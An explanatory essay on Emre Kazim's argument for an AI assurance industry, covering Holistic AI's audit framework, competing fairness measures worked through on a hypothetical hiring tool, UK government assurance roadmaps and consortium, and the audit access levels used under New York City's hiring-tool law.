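# Emre Kazim's case for an AI assurance industry and third-party audit

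## Emre Kazim, Holistic AI and what AI assurance means

Emre Kazim trained as a philosopher and co-founded Holistic AI with the computer scientist Adriano Koshiyama. The London company checks AI systems and sells software for managing their risks. Kazim argues that people will have good reason to trust AI only once there is an industry to examine it, much as accountancy firms examine company accounts. This work is usually called AI assurance. It involves gathering evidence on whether an AI system meets stated requirements, and communicating it so that others can judge whether to trust the system. Kazim has made the case in interviews and in papers with many co-authors. Koshiyama led the main paper, so the positions in them are not always Kazim's alone.

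Holistic AI's official biography, *Emre Kazim*, lists a chemistry degree followed by a doctorate in philosophy, which Kazim finished at King's College London in 2016. His first book, *Kant on conscience* (2017), argued that Kant's scattered accounts of conscience (as a feeling, a court, the voice of God) all describe one coherent thing. He told Leavy, in *The Rise of Algorithmic Auditing*, that he was then drawn into what people were calling digital ethics by an article on how digital technology was unsettling the state and why the social contract needed rethinking.

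In 2018 he joined the computer science department at University College London (UCL) "by accident", as he told Behrens in a November 2022 interview, *5 Q's for Emre Kazim, COO and Co-Founder of Holistic AI*. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, over the use of Facebook data in political campaigns, had recently broken. American courts were using algorithms to estimate who would reoffend, and Amazon had retired a recruiting tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Engineers in the department wanted a way to show the public that an algorithm was trustworthy. Koshiyama, then a doctoral student there, was working on technical tests, while Kazim was following regulation and questions of consent and explanation. They set out to work out how to assess an algorithm properly in engineering terms and how to explain the result to citizens, customers and regulators who are not engineers.

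Their answer was an audit framework, which Koshiyama drew up with co-authors. *Towards algorithm auditing* (Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues, 2024) sets it out, and appeared as a preprint in 2021 before its journal publication in 2024. The 22 authors include people from Unilever, Cisco, the UK tax authority and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), then the British government's advisory body on the subject. The team piloted the framework with organisations and, Kazim told Behrens, spun out the company once they had seen it work. Holistic AI dates its founding to 2020, so if he has the order right, the pilots began before the framework was published.

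### The terms, applied to a hiring tool

Suppose an employer buys a tool that reads CVs, ranks the applicants and selects the highest-ranked for interview. An algorithm audit of that tool is a structured examination of the system, its data and its management against chosen criteria. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023) distinguishes several kinds. A technical audit would compare the CVs that go in with the rankings that come out. A compliance audit would check whether the vendor had completed the steps that law or policy required. A regulatory inspection would involve an official body monitoring the tool's behaviour over time. A sociotechnical audit would examine the tool's wider effects on hiring, such as whether applicants had begun tailoring their CVs to it. The institute treats all of these as outside scrutiny, usually of a system already in use. Koshiyama and colleagues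 use "audit" more loosely, to include internal work and checks during development.

Assurance includes audits, but also impact assessments before launch, performance tests, and reporting the results to people who need them. CDEI's *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021) arranges these techniques along a spectrum, from impact assessment, which relies on judgement, to formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system satisfies a requirement. The CDEI adds that nobody can formally guarantee that an AI system's outputs are fair.

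It also matters who does the checking. In a first-party assessment, the vendor tests its own ranking tool. In a second-party assessment, the employer, which did not build the tool but has an interest in it, tests it before signing the contract. In a third-party audit, the auditor is an organisation that neither built the tool nor uses it.

Certification is a formal statement that a system, organisation or person meets a standard, and accreditation is an official check that those who test or certify are competent and impartial. ICAEW's *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025) reports an example that Tim McGarr of the British Standards Institution (BSI) gave at a 2025 conference of accountants. BSI certifies organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS) checks that bodies such as BSI do this work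 properly. If the vendor of the ranking tool held such a certificate, the employer would know that the vendor manages its AI in an orderly way, but would still need tests of the tool itself to find out whether it treats men and women alike.

Much of this structure is still being built. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) found that certificates of competence in AI assurance existed but that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any. UKAS has since described its project to accredit the bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. Lukasz Szpruch of the Alan Turing Institute, a co-author of the audit framework, told the same conference that the term "AI assurance" has no fixed definition.

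### The model: a financial audit

A company's directors draw up its annual accounts. Shareholders and lenders rely on the figures but cannot check them, and the directors may have reasons to make them look better than they are. So an outside accountancy firm samples transactions, confirms balances with the bank and tests the company's internal controls. Accounting standards set out how the company must record a sale or a loss, and auditing standards set out how the auditor must check the accounts. The auditor then publishes an opinion with the accounts (in Britain, on whether they give a "true and fair view") and qualifies or withholds it if the evidence is insufficient. A regulator, in Britain the Financial Reporting Council, inspects audit firms' work and can fine them.

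The CDEI takes five elements from the accountants' definition of assurance, and the ranking tool fits them fairly well. There are three parties (the vendor, the assessor and the employer who will rely on the result), a subject matter (the rankings), criteria, evidence and a conclusion. The criteria fit least well. Accountants inherit theirs from an assurance architecture that Mark Cankett, a Deloitte partner who spoke alongside McGarr, said was more than 200 years old. Someone assessing a hiring tool has far fewer established criteria to draw on and may have to choose which to apply.

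Kazim also thinks the comparison is limited, but for a different reason. He told Behrens that financial auditing usually just accounts for "the state of play". Holistic AI starts by asking where a system operates, who in the business is responsible for it and which risks apply. For example, a hiring system needs a bias test, but a trading algorithm does not. The company then tests for those risks, proposes remedies for what it finds, and calls the system assured once the client has carried them out. He likened this to medical diagnosis in 2022 and again at the 2025 conference. The change of metaphor matters because doctors judge the health of patients they have treated, whereas financial auditors are not supposed to vouch for accounts they have repaired.

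### What the framework covers

Koshiyama and colleagues divide the work into four activities. *Development* means building and documenting the system, *assessment* means evaluating how it behaves, and *mitigation* means improving the results. *Assurance*, used here in a narrower sense than the general one, is the final declaration that the system conforms to predetermined standards, practices or regulations. The sequence repeats because a fix usually means retraining the model and assessing it again. The declaration covers only the criteria used. They warn that a system can pass an audit against one code and still break a law that the code leaves out.

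Assessment covers four risk areas, which the framework calls verticals. How deeply an auditor can test each one depends on how much of the system the auditor may see. For the ranking tool they come to something like this:

| Risk area | What the auditor wants to know | A possible test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explainability | Can users and developers understand why the tool ranks as it does? | Measure which parts of a CV move the ranking most, and see whether a rejected applicant could get a usable reason |
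| Robustness | Is the tool accurate, secure and stable? | Alter CVs slightly and see whether the order holds |
| Fairness | Does it treat groups of applicants unfairly? | Compare selection rates and error rates between groups |
| Privacy | Does it leak personal data? | Try to work out from its answers whether a given person's CV was in the training data |

The areas overlap, sometimes helpfully. In one of the paper's examples, an explainability test exposed a fairness problem. A model for processing mortgage applications did not take the applicant's sex as an input, but when analysts broke down its reasoning by sex, they found that income weighed more heavily for women than for men. In other cases the areas conflict. An auditor who wants to check fairness by ethnicity needs data on ethnicity, but a strict privacy rule would block access to it.

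By July 2025 Kazim was describing the company's process as three layers around these tests. According to ICAEW, the first is technical, and the second covers controls and documentation: who is responsible, who reports to whom, and how a problem gets escalated. In the third, the company considers its appetite for risk and asks itself, "Do we really want to do this?" He thinks of the layers as interacting, so a poor result in the bias test might lead the employer to reconsider whether to rank applicants by machine at all.

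### From "ethics" to "audit"

That last question sounds like an ethical one, but Kazim had stopped using the word. "Ethics is too contentious," he told Behrens. Everyone has an ethical outlook and will argue for it, so a company that declares an algorithm ethical has entered a political dispute. He also distrusted the ethics boards and consultancies that were then offering clear answers, because he did not think tiny groups of people should make such judgments. He would keep a board for the occasional case that is legal but morally dubious. For ordinary assessments he wanted something "systematic, scalable, rational", and businesses already understood the word "audit".

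The change of vocabulary also fits the history of the field given in *Systematizing Audit in Algorithmic Recruitment* (Kazim, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2021), in which AI ethics moves from published principles to engineering processes and then to assurance and audit. But the change is less clear-cut than the interview suggests, since the 2024 framework paper still describes an audit as formal assurance that algorithms are "legal, ethical and safe".

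One objection is that someone has to choose what the systematic test measures, and that choice is an ethical judgement. Kazim and colleagues list six measures of bias for hiring tools, and two of them can give conflicting results for the same tool. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and recruiters reading every CV by hand would call 60 of the men and 30 of the women qualified. A tool that always agreed with the recruiters would invite exactly those people. Its impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group, would be 30% ÷ 60% = 0.5, a large disparity. But its equal opportunity difference, which is the gap between the shares of qualified women and of qualified men that it invites, would be zero, a perfect score.

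If the tool is adjusted to invite 45 men and 45 women, taking the qualified first, the impact ratio rises to 1. Every qualified woman gets an interview, but only 45 of the 60 qualified men do, so the equal opportunity difference is now 100% − 75% = 25 percentage points. More testing will not settle which version is fairer. That depends partly on whether the recruiters' verdicts should be the standard for who is qualified. Kazim and colleagues suggest manual screening as one way to establish who was rightly selected, but Kazim told Leavy that people have all sorts of biases they do not realise they have.

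Koshiyama and colleagues concede much of this in the framework paper. They write that ideas of fairness rest on "substantive value claims" from different philosophical traditions, and they link competing measures of fairness to different worldviews, equality of opportunity and equality of outcome. They state that no algorithm can satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness at once. When risk areas conflict, they write, there is hardly ever a solution, "only trade-offs to be managed", and the right balance depends partly on the values of the organisation that runs the system.

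Their treatment of the concession is less satisfying. In one illustration, the paper plots many versions of a model by bias and accuracy. The designer sets limits, a bias score between −0.1 and 0.1 and an accuracy of at least 0.53, and three versions meet them. The result depends on those limits, which the designer is supposed to choose by talking to the business and end users and by looking at best practice, standards and regulation. The end user of a hiring tool would ordinarily be the recruiter. Job applicants have no definite place in the procedure, although they are the ones affected by the tool's errors. Kazim worried that ethics boards would let a few people decide for everyone, and the same objection applies to a threshold agreed between a vendor and its client.

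Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022), in *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, take the objection further, arguing that an audit of hiring software has to examine whether the intentions behind it are well founded, as well as whether it works as intended. A tool that claims to read personality from a face on video might give scores that are stable, explainable and equal across groups, yet measure nothing that matters for the job. Kazim and colleagues call the nature of what a tool assesses "a critical point of contention" and rate the analysis of facial expressions as higher risk. They ask for stronger mitigation, but do not ask whether the practice has any scientific basis.

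Kazim does have a defence, which is to separate setting the criteria from testing against them. In financial auditing, a standard-setter decides in the open what counts as profit, and auditors apply that rule in the same way to every client. Kazim told Behrens he expected something similar for AI, with a generally accepted best practice and firms competing on how they deliver an assessment rather than on what counts as one. Someone would still have to make the ethical choice, but it would be a public body, and anyone could challenge its decision. This depends on having standards, and in September 2025 the UK government reported that technical standards for AI systems and for assurance were still developing, which left it unclear what either should be held to. Until those standards settle, the vendor, the employer and whichever auditor they hire will largely choose the measure and threshold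 for a hiring tool, except where a law has already set them.

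## The argument for an assurance profession, and the UK roadmap of 2021

Kazim expects that vendors and the auditors they hire will no longer choose the measures and thresholds once there are public standards and a profession to apply them. His argument has five steps, which are spread across his interview with Behrens and the papers he co-signed.

1. Algorithms now make decisions that matter to people who cannot check them. *Familiar methods can help to ensure trustworthy AI*, a summary of the audit framework on the OECD's AI policy site, foresees "billions" of algorithms, many of them working in real time with little human involvement.
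2. People therefore need evidence from someone other than the developer, because developers seldom volunteer it. Barrance, Kazim and colleagues (2022), in *Overview and commentary of the CDEI's extended roadmap*, give the example of HireVue. This hiring-software company published an explanation of its AI after a privacy group had complained about it to the US Federal Trade Commission.
3. Auditors need a shared method. Without one they will compete on what counts as an assessment, when Kazim wants them to compete on how they deliver it.
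4. Law will create the demand. Kazim told Behrens that the EU's AI Act would become the de facto global rule, as the EU's data protection regulation had for privacy. Koshiyama and colleagues, in a later post on the OECD site, pointed to two laws that already require audits: New York City's law on hiring tools and the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms.
5. A profession will then form, with certificates for systems or for engineers, and insurance will follow. Koshiyama and colleagues expect insurers to base their premiums on the kinds of risk that an audit examines, such as bias and robustness.

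Kazim was speaking for himself when he made the points about a shared method and EU law, while the predictions about certification and insurance come from the joint work. He was more cautious in the interview, where he said a mature market was "some years away" and compared describing it to looking into a "magic ball".

Outside evidence about AI systems can come from sources other than an assurance industry. The CDEI credits Joy Buolamwini's research at MIT with uncovering racial and gender bias in AI services from Microsoft, IBM and Amazon, and no client had commissioned that work. Regulators can also inspect systems, but the CDEI argues that they would not have the capacity to keep up alone. Academics have no duty to check every hiring tool on the market, so routine checking would fall to firms that do it for a living. This is a reasonable case for having an industry, but it does not guarantee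 that the industry's work will be good.

That depends mostly on the shared method. For example, the hiring tool always agreed with its recruiters, so it invited 60% of the men and 30% of the women. An auditor who measured the equal opportunity difference would pass it, but one who measured the impact ratio would probably fail it. If both can call their work an audit, the vendor can hire the one who will pass the tool, and an employer who sees the certificate will never hear of the other auditor. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* calls this sort of thing "audit-washing" and warns that a poor audit can excuse the harms it was supposed to reduce.

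### The 2021 roadmap

The CDEI made a similar case to the British government in December 2021. The foreword to the short version of its roadmap likened AI assurance to auditing and to "kitemarking", a reference to the quality mark BSI awards to products. The CDEI also had an economic motive, as it expected AI assurance to become a significant industry like cyber security. According to the extended version, the UK's cyber security industry employed 43,000 people and contributed nearly £4 billion to the economy in 2019.

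The roadmap's central idea is justified trust, meaning trust that rests on evidence that a system deserves it. The CDEI distinguishes whether people trust a system from whether it is trustworthy. An employer can misplace its trust in a ranking tool that discriminates, or lose the benefit of a good tool by refusing to use it. Justified trust requires someone to find out whether the tool is trustworthy, which the CDEI calls the information problem. They must then explain the result to employers, applicants and regulators at a level each can use, which it calls the communication problem.

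The CDEI set six priorities:

| Priority | What the CDEI wanted |
| --- | --- |
| Demand | Companies ask for evidence on all the risks they answer for, and not just those that threaten their reputation |
| Market | Independent firms, large and small, supply the checks that companies cannot do well in-house |
| Standards | Standards bodies agree on management processes and on ways to measure things like bias |
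| Profession | Existing professional and accreditation bodies test whether their models would work for AI |
| Regulation | Regulators turn their concerns into requirements that an assessor can check |
| Independent research | Companies let outside researchers find and report flaws, as many do in cyber security |

The CDEI borrowed two things from accountancy: the form of an assessment, with its three parties and agreed criteria, and the idea that assessors should themselves be checked. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, can accredit an accountancy firm and also qualifies individual auditors. The CDEI wanted bodies that would "check the checkers" in AI. It also drew on cyber security and product safety, because it thought AI assurance involves too many disciplines for any existing profession to be a complete model.

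The CDEI's roadmap said that without commonly accepted standards, existing AI "auditing" was more like "advisory" work, useful but heavily dependent on the judgement of the person doing it. Its remedy was more modest than Kazim's talk of a generally accepted best practice might suggest. It thought standards bodies could agree on how to measure bias, but it did not expect universal pass marks, since people disagree about acceptable performance and the right level varies with the use. Two auditors would then get the same impact ratio for a hiring tool, but someone would still have to decide whether the ratio was good enough.

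The CDEI also thought that even a mature assurance industry could fail. Its examples were Volkswagen, which programmed cars to show false emissions figures in tests, and the credit rating agencies that gave top ratings to mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The agencies are the more awkward example for advocates of an assurance industry, because they were established third parties whose business was to assess risk.

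### How much of the roadmap came from UCL

ICAEW reports that the work of Kazim and his UCL colleagues "fed into" the roadmap. It does not explain how, but other evidence supports the link. The CDEI drew on pilot projects it ran with private companies in partnership with UCL researchers. Ghazi Ahamat of the CDEI co-wrote the audit framework with Koshiyama and colleagues. The CDEI also gives Holistic AI as its example of a company that sells risk assessment, and lists the framework's four risk areas when describing the product.

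UCL was therefore one of several sources for the roadmap, which names neither Kazim nor any other UCL researcher. The CDEI also drew on literature reviews, interviews and workshops with experts, a comparison with assurance in other industries, and its own projects in recruitment, policing and defence. Because Ahamat worked on the framework, the CDEI and UCL may have influenced each other. The roadmap is not fully independent support for Kazim's argument, since some of the same people worked on both.

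### Where the comparison with accountancy breaks down

In August 2022 Kazim and five colleagues at Holistic AI, led by Ethan Barrance, published a commentary on the roadmap. They welcomed most of it but objected to its comparisons with accounting and cyber security. Both are mature industries with established regulation, certification and standards, and Barrance and colleagues argue that neither is as broad as AI assurance. Different kinds of AI need different tests, and the assurer has to make the results intelligible to companies, government and the public without oversimplifying them. AI also changes faster than standards bodies work, so a standard may be out of date before it is finished.

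The complaint about breadth is a little unfair to the CDEI, which had written that risks differ between sectors and between uses within a sector. The complaint about speed is stronger, but it also counts against Kazim's argument, because auditors will have no settled method to share if standards cannot keep up with the technology. Barrance and colleagues do not resolve this problem. They call technical standards necessary, but in the same paper they doubt that the standards then in preparation would do much to reduce harm in the near future.

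A partial solution is to standardise how a company manages its AI. A rule that someone must monitor the ranking tool and record its errors still applies when the model changes, though a company could follow the rule and sell a biased tool anyway. The CDEI recommended starting with management standards, and gave ISO/IEC 42001, which was then in development, as an example.

Kazim called the comparison "limited" in his interview with Behrens because his company does more than a financial auditor. According to the commentary, what an AI auditor examines is harder to define. These reservations weaken the prediction that AI auditing will grow into a profession as accountancy did, but not the basic reason for bringing in an outsider, which is that the developer has an interest in the result. Neither Kazim nor the commentary mentions a further difference: British law requires larger companies to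 have their accounts audited, so accountants do not have to persuade them to buy an audit.

Reliable certification was a distant goal in 2022, but firms were already selling assurance. In their commentary, Barrance and colleagues write that these firms give "implicit accreditation", in effect taking on the risk and responsibility if a system they have approved fails. If a ranking tool turned out to discriminate, the assurer that had approved it would share the blame, with no official certificate to rely on. Barrance and colleagues call for some way to divide that risk between the assurer and the developer.

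The worry is plausible, but Barrance and colleagues cite no case of an assurer being harmed by a client's failure, and they do not say whether they mean legal liability or damage to reputation. All six authors worked for a company that would gain from carrying less of the risk. Dividing the risk would also weaken an assurer's reason to test carefully, because it would have less to lose.

### The market since 2021

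In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government estimated that the country's AI assurance market had a gross value added of £1.01 billion in 2024 (roughly, the value of what firms produce minus what they buy in to produce it). It said this could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption came down, which would require growth of about 30% a year. Such forecasts are rough. In June 2026 BCS, the professional body for computing, repeated the £18.8 billion figure in its announcement *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, but also quoted Sue Daley of the trade association techUK, who expected the market to grow perhaps six-fold in a decade.

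The UK government gives two counts of the firms, 524 and 161, without explaining the difference. They probably measure different things. The 524 are companies "operating in the market", which could include foreign firms with British business and companies that sell assurance alongside other services. The 161 are "UK-based assurance firms", which sounds like a narrower group. The government gives the £1.01 billion figure alongside the larger count, so it covers more than the 161 firms. The government also describes third-party firms as a relatively small part of the market, so the industry Kazim argues for is a good deal smaller than £1.01 billion.

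This market developed without the shared method. The UK government called the quality of what firms were selling "currently unclear", and cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. The government considered certifying the people who do assurance, certifying processes such as bias audits, and accrediting firms. It decided to start with the people because it thought the market was too immature for the other two.

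Its reasons are similar to those in the 2022 commentary. A certified process stays fixed while good practice changes, and a certificate may suggest a consensus that does not exist. Certification can also be slow and expensive. The UK government cited the Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying the security of IT products, where approval took six months to a year on average.

The plan therefore reverses Kazim's order by putting the profession before an agreed method. The UK government also excluded the certification of AI products from the roadmap. An employer may one day be able to confirm that the person who tested a ranking tool is qualified, but the plan offers no certificate for the tool itself, which is one of the things *Familiar methods can help to ensure trustworthy AI* proposed.

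### The consortium and the fund in 2026

The Ada Lovelace Institute considered the question of a profession in *Going pro?* (July 2025), two months before the government's roadmap. Lara Groves, a senior researcher there, told BCS that the institute's research supported professionalisation as a way to help developers and deployers show that they are trustworthy. The institute is a founding member of the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) launched in June 2026. BCS leads the consortium, and the other members are UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts.

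The consortium has an initial term of one year. According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, it must produce a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process, and a list of the information that assessors need from their clients. It will also advise on whether the profession should rely on certification or registration. When the consortium launched, techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) reported demand for assurance but no profession yet able to deliver it credibly. In September, techUK's *One year on* reported that the code and the framework were still in progress and that the field had no professional body.

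Progress has been slow. In 2021 the CDEI promised a forum of UKAS, BCS, ICAEW and the Financial Reporting Council to work out options for a profession. Nearly five years later, UKAS and BCS are working on much the same task. ICAEW and the Financial Reporting Council are not among the founding members, although in ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, its head of tech policy, Esther Mallowah, had welcomed the 2025 plan's focus on independence, competence and ethics. The code will also be voluntary, so a firm that makes its money by passing clients easily has little reason to sign it unless clients start to insist.

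The government also promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund to develop new ways of testing highly capable AI, with applications to open in spring 2026. In January it announced a Centre for AI Measurement at NPL, Britain's national measurement institute. NPL called the centre a "cornerstone" of the fund, and ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* described it as part of the £11 million. DSIT's contract notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), records a direct award to NPL of £10.5 million before VAT for the four years to March 2030. If the award comes out of the fund, it uses nearly all of the £11 million. In September techUK was still discussing what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications".

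Still, the centre may do more for a shared method than a round of small grants would have. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, the programme for an event scheduled for 10 November 2026, lists work on defining what a test measures, quantifying the uncertainty in the result and making assessments comparable. Without all three, nobody can tell whether two auditors of the same ranking tool disagree about the tool or only about how to test it.

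### Law, and the other sources of demand

The prediction about law has fared worst so far. Like Kazim, Barrance and colleagues expected the EU's AI Act to have effects well beyond Europe, and they listed systems that control access to employment among those the Act treats as high-risk. But in July 2026 an amendment took effect that postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The vendor of a ranking tool therefore has until at least December 2027 to comply.

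Even then, the Act may bring auditors less work than Kazim's argument requires. Article 43, as adopted in 2024, allows the provider of a hiring tool to carry out the required conformity assessment itself. The provider must produce evidence, and may well pay for help with it, but the Act does not require it to hire a third party. New York City's law does require an independent audit of hiring tools, but it covers only one kind of risk and applies only in that city. Barrance and colleagues expected employers to extend those audits to tools they used elsewhere.

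Demand can also come from other businesses. techUK reports that investors are asking for assurance evidence before investing, that insurers consider it when deciding on cover, and that buyers are starting to write AI governance into contracts. techUK gives no figures, and as a trade association with assurance firms among its members, it has an interest in showing that demand exists. Commercial demand can also leave some risks unchecked. In 2021, when demand came mainly from companies worried about their reputations, the CDEI pointed out that a company can order checks on only the risks its customers have heard of.

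Insurance might correct for that, since an insurer loses money on any risk it overlooks. Koshiyama and colleagues predicted that high-risk sectors would have to carry indemnity insurance, in line with the EU's planned AI Liability Directive, but the European Commission dropped the directive in 2025. Insurers who take an interest now do so for commercial reasons. To price the risk of a ranking tool from its audit, they would need to know that another auditor would have reached a similar result. techUK acknowledges that providers' claims are difficult to compare without common benchmarks and metrics.

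## How deep an audit goes

Two auditors of the same ranking tool can also disagree because the vendor gave them different access. Koshiyama and colleagues therefore sort audits into seven levels of access. At Level 1 the auditor only reads documents and has no access to the system, while at Level 7 the auditor sees everything the developer sees. Researchers more often distinguish two kinds of audit, "black-box" and "white-box", but this split leaves out most of the options a company has.

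### The seven levels

Koshiyama and colleagues define the levels in a short notation. For the ranking tool, x is the input (the data in a CV) and f is the model, so f(x) is the tool's decision on that CV. The outcome, y, is what the tool is meant to predict, such as a record of whether the applicant was qualified. The parameters, θ (theta), are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts to reduce the loss. The loss, L, is a formula for how far the tool's decisions are from the recorded outcomes.

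| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do | What stays hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Process access | Documents and checklists | Check whether the vendor followed a sensible procedure | How the tool behaves |
| 2. Model access, f(·) | The ability to submit made-up CVs | Change a man's name to a woman's and see whether the decision changes | The real CVs, which the made-up ones may not resemble |
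| 3. Input access, f(x) | The CVs from the tool's training and validation, with its decision on each | Compare selection rates between groups; build a simpler model that imitates the tool and suggests its reasons | Who was qualified |
| 4. Outcome access, f(x), y | The recorded outcomes as well | Measure accuracy and compare error rates between groups | The parameters and the type of model |
| 5. Parameter control, f_θ(x), y | The ability to change the parameters | See whether the bias results hold when the parameters shift a little | The type of model and the goal of its training |
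| 6. Learning goal, L(f_θ(x), y) | The loss as well | Retrain the tool and measure how much accuracy a less biased version would lose | The type of model |
| 7. White-box | Everything | Question the choice of model itself and test its security fully | Nothing about the model |

An auditor at a lower level can sometimes approximate a deeper test, but only by making assumptions. The company also has to disclose more as the levels rise. At Level 2 it shares no data, at Levels 3 and 4 it needs a data-sharing agreement, and at Level 7 it must reveal trade secrets.

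The notation leaves out each applicant's sex or ethnicity, which an auditor needs to test for group fairness. If nobody recorded this information, even a Level 7 auditor cannot compare the groups directly.

### One tool, two results

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for jobs through the ranking tool, with these results:

| | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applied | 500 | 500 |
| Selected | 200 | 150 |
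| Qualified | 250 | 180 |
| Qualified and selected | 175 | 126 |

A Level 3 auditor sees only the first two rows. The tool selected 40% of the men and 30% of the women, so the impact ratio is 0.75. US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, point out that this "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb and not the legal standard for discrimination. The auditor would report a possible problem.

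A Level 4 auditor also sees the other two rows. The tool selected 70% of the qualified men and 70% of the qualified women, so the equal opportunity difference is zero. Koshiyama and colleagues use a related measure, the average odds difference, which also counts the unqualified people who were selected. The tool selected 25 of the 250 unqualified men (10%) and 24 of the 320 unqualified women (7.5%). Averaging that gap of 2.5 points with the gap of zero among the qualified gives 1.25 percentage points, which is still very small, so the tool passes this test even though it failed the other one.

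The second test relies on the "qualified" label being accurate, so the Level 4 auditor has not necessarily corrected the Level 3 auditor. The label covers 50% of the men but only 36% of the women. Suppose it came from managers who underrated women, and 250 of the women were really qualified. The tool selected only 150 women in total, so it selected at most 60% of the qualified women, compared with 70% of the qualified men. It would then fail the second test by at least ten points instead of passing.

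Levels 5 and 6 do not help with this, because the auditor still works from the same y. Level 7 includes the developer's documents, which may describe where the label came from, but seeing all the model's parameters would not show how the managers reached their ratings. The auditor would need to know who rated the applicants and on what instructions, and might want other people to rate a sample again. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call access to this kind of information "outside-the-box" and treat it separately from access to the model. For the hiring tool, outside-the-box access may matter more than several of the seven levels.

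### Why outsiders see less

Koshiyama and colleagues also suggest external auditors for Levels 2 to 5 and either external or internal auditors for Level 6. They suggest internal auditors for Level 7 because full access may require agreements on confidentiality and intellectual property.

This is awkward in a paper that argues for a new auditing industry. Its example of a Level 7 system is a self-driving vehicle, and it recommends white-box oversight where risks are medium to high. The riskiest systems would then get their deepest examination from the developer's own staff or consultants. The paper's example for Level 3 is recruitment. At that level, an outside auditor of the tool above would find the ratio of 0.75 but could not discover that the tool treated qualified men and women alike.

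Outsiders can work at Level 7, though, and Kazim and Koshiyama have done so. MindBridge is a Canadian company whose software searches financial records for unusual transactions, mainly for accountants. In a September press release, MindBridge (2021) announced that UCL's consulting arm had audited its algorithms at Level 7, and named the two men as the experts. In an undated case study, Holistic AI describes a Level 7 audit of more than 60 MindBridge algorithms as its own work. This is probably the same audit, although the case study mentions only privacy, explainability and robustness, while the press release also lists bias.

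According to MindBridge, the auditors ran the algorithms with different settings and data, compared the results with those of separate validation code, and interviewed the chief technology officer and other staff. Every algorithm passed, with a "green" rating in all four risk areas. The rating for bias was probably the easiest to earn, since MindBridge says its algorithms do not use data from identifiable people.

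MindBridge published the ratings and a description of the method. It kept the full report for customers, and for regulators and others who rely on the algorithms and ask to see it. The public therefore knows that the algorithms passed, but not how narrowly, or whether MindBridge had to fix anything first. A regulator can inspect financial auditors' private working papers, but in 2021 nobody had that role for a Level 7 algorithm audit.

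MindBridge had also chosen to open its system. In a case study published on the UK government's website in September 2023, Holistic AI wrote that clients decide which risks an audit covers and can tailor the depth of the analysis. It acknowledged that the level of access could limit an audit's depth. A client with something to hide could therefore buy a shallow audit. An outside rule on the right level for each kind of system would help. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, gave UCL a grant to develop a tool for identifying that level.

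### What New York's law asks for

Legislators can also set the level of an audit. Koshiyama and colleagues read the EU's Digital Services Act as requiring only Level 1, a check on how online platforms manage risk. They say New York City's Local Law 144, which covers hiring tools, requires Level 4.

That second reading conflicts with their own scheme. Since July 2023 the law has required employers who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Neither calculation uses y, and Koshiyama and colleagues place this kind of test at Level 3. They may have slipped because they use "outcome" for both the tool's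 decisions and the record of who was really qualified.

The law may not require even Level 3. Gerchick and colleagues note that it does not specify what access an auditor must have, and an auditor could calculate the ratios from a spreadsheet of applicants, their groups and the tool's decisions, without running the tool. Employers with too little data of their own may use test data. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the "scores" of invented applicants came from a random number generator. With enough invented applicants, the groups' results in such an audit will be roughly equal whatever the tool does.

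The law sets no pass mark either, so an employer could publish the ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, prefer to call the audit a "disparate impact" study, because it measures one type of bias against a narrow set of groups.

Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits, published in 44 reports up to November 2024. Holistic AI was the auditor for 20% of the reports, and no other auditor had a larger share. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits, but many of the other ratios were hard to trust because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants.

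Gerchick and colleagues calculated the highest and lowest ratios that the missing people could produce. Suppose 50 more people, all women, had applied through the tool above without stating their sex. If the tool rejected them all, it selected 150 of 550 women, or 27%. If it selected them all, it selected 200 of 550, or 36%. Dividing by the men's 40% gives an impact ratio anywhere from 0.68 to 0.91, so the auditor could not tell whether the true ratio was above or below 0.8. By this method, 70% of the ratios that they could check might really have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the assumption is extreme, and when they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure fell to 28%.

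Small samples can also make an audit's results unreliable. In *NYC AI Audit Law*, Fleischer-Black compared five early audits. One, for the insurer The Hartford, covered two jobs with about 140 applications each and came with a warning that the ratios "may be volatile or meaningless".

Many employers publish no audit. Fleischer-Black reports that some told their lawyers and auditors that the law doesn't cover their tool because people have enough say in their hiring decisions. Since employers largely judge for themselves whether the law applies, Wright and colleagues argue that a missing audit does not prove that an employer has broken it.

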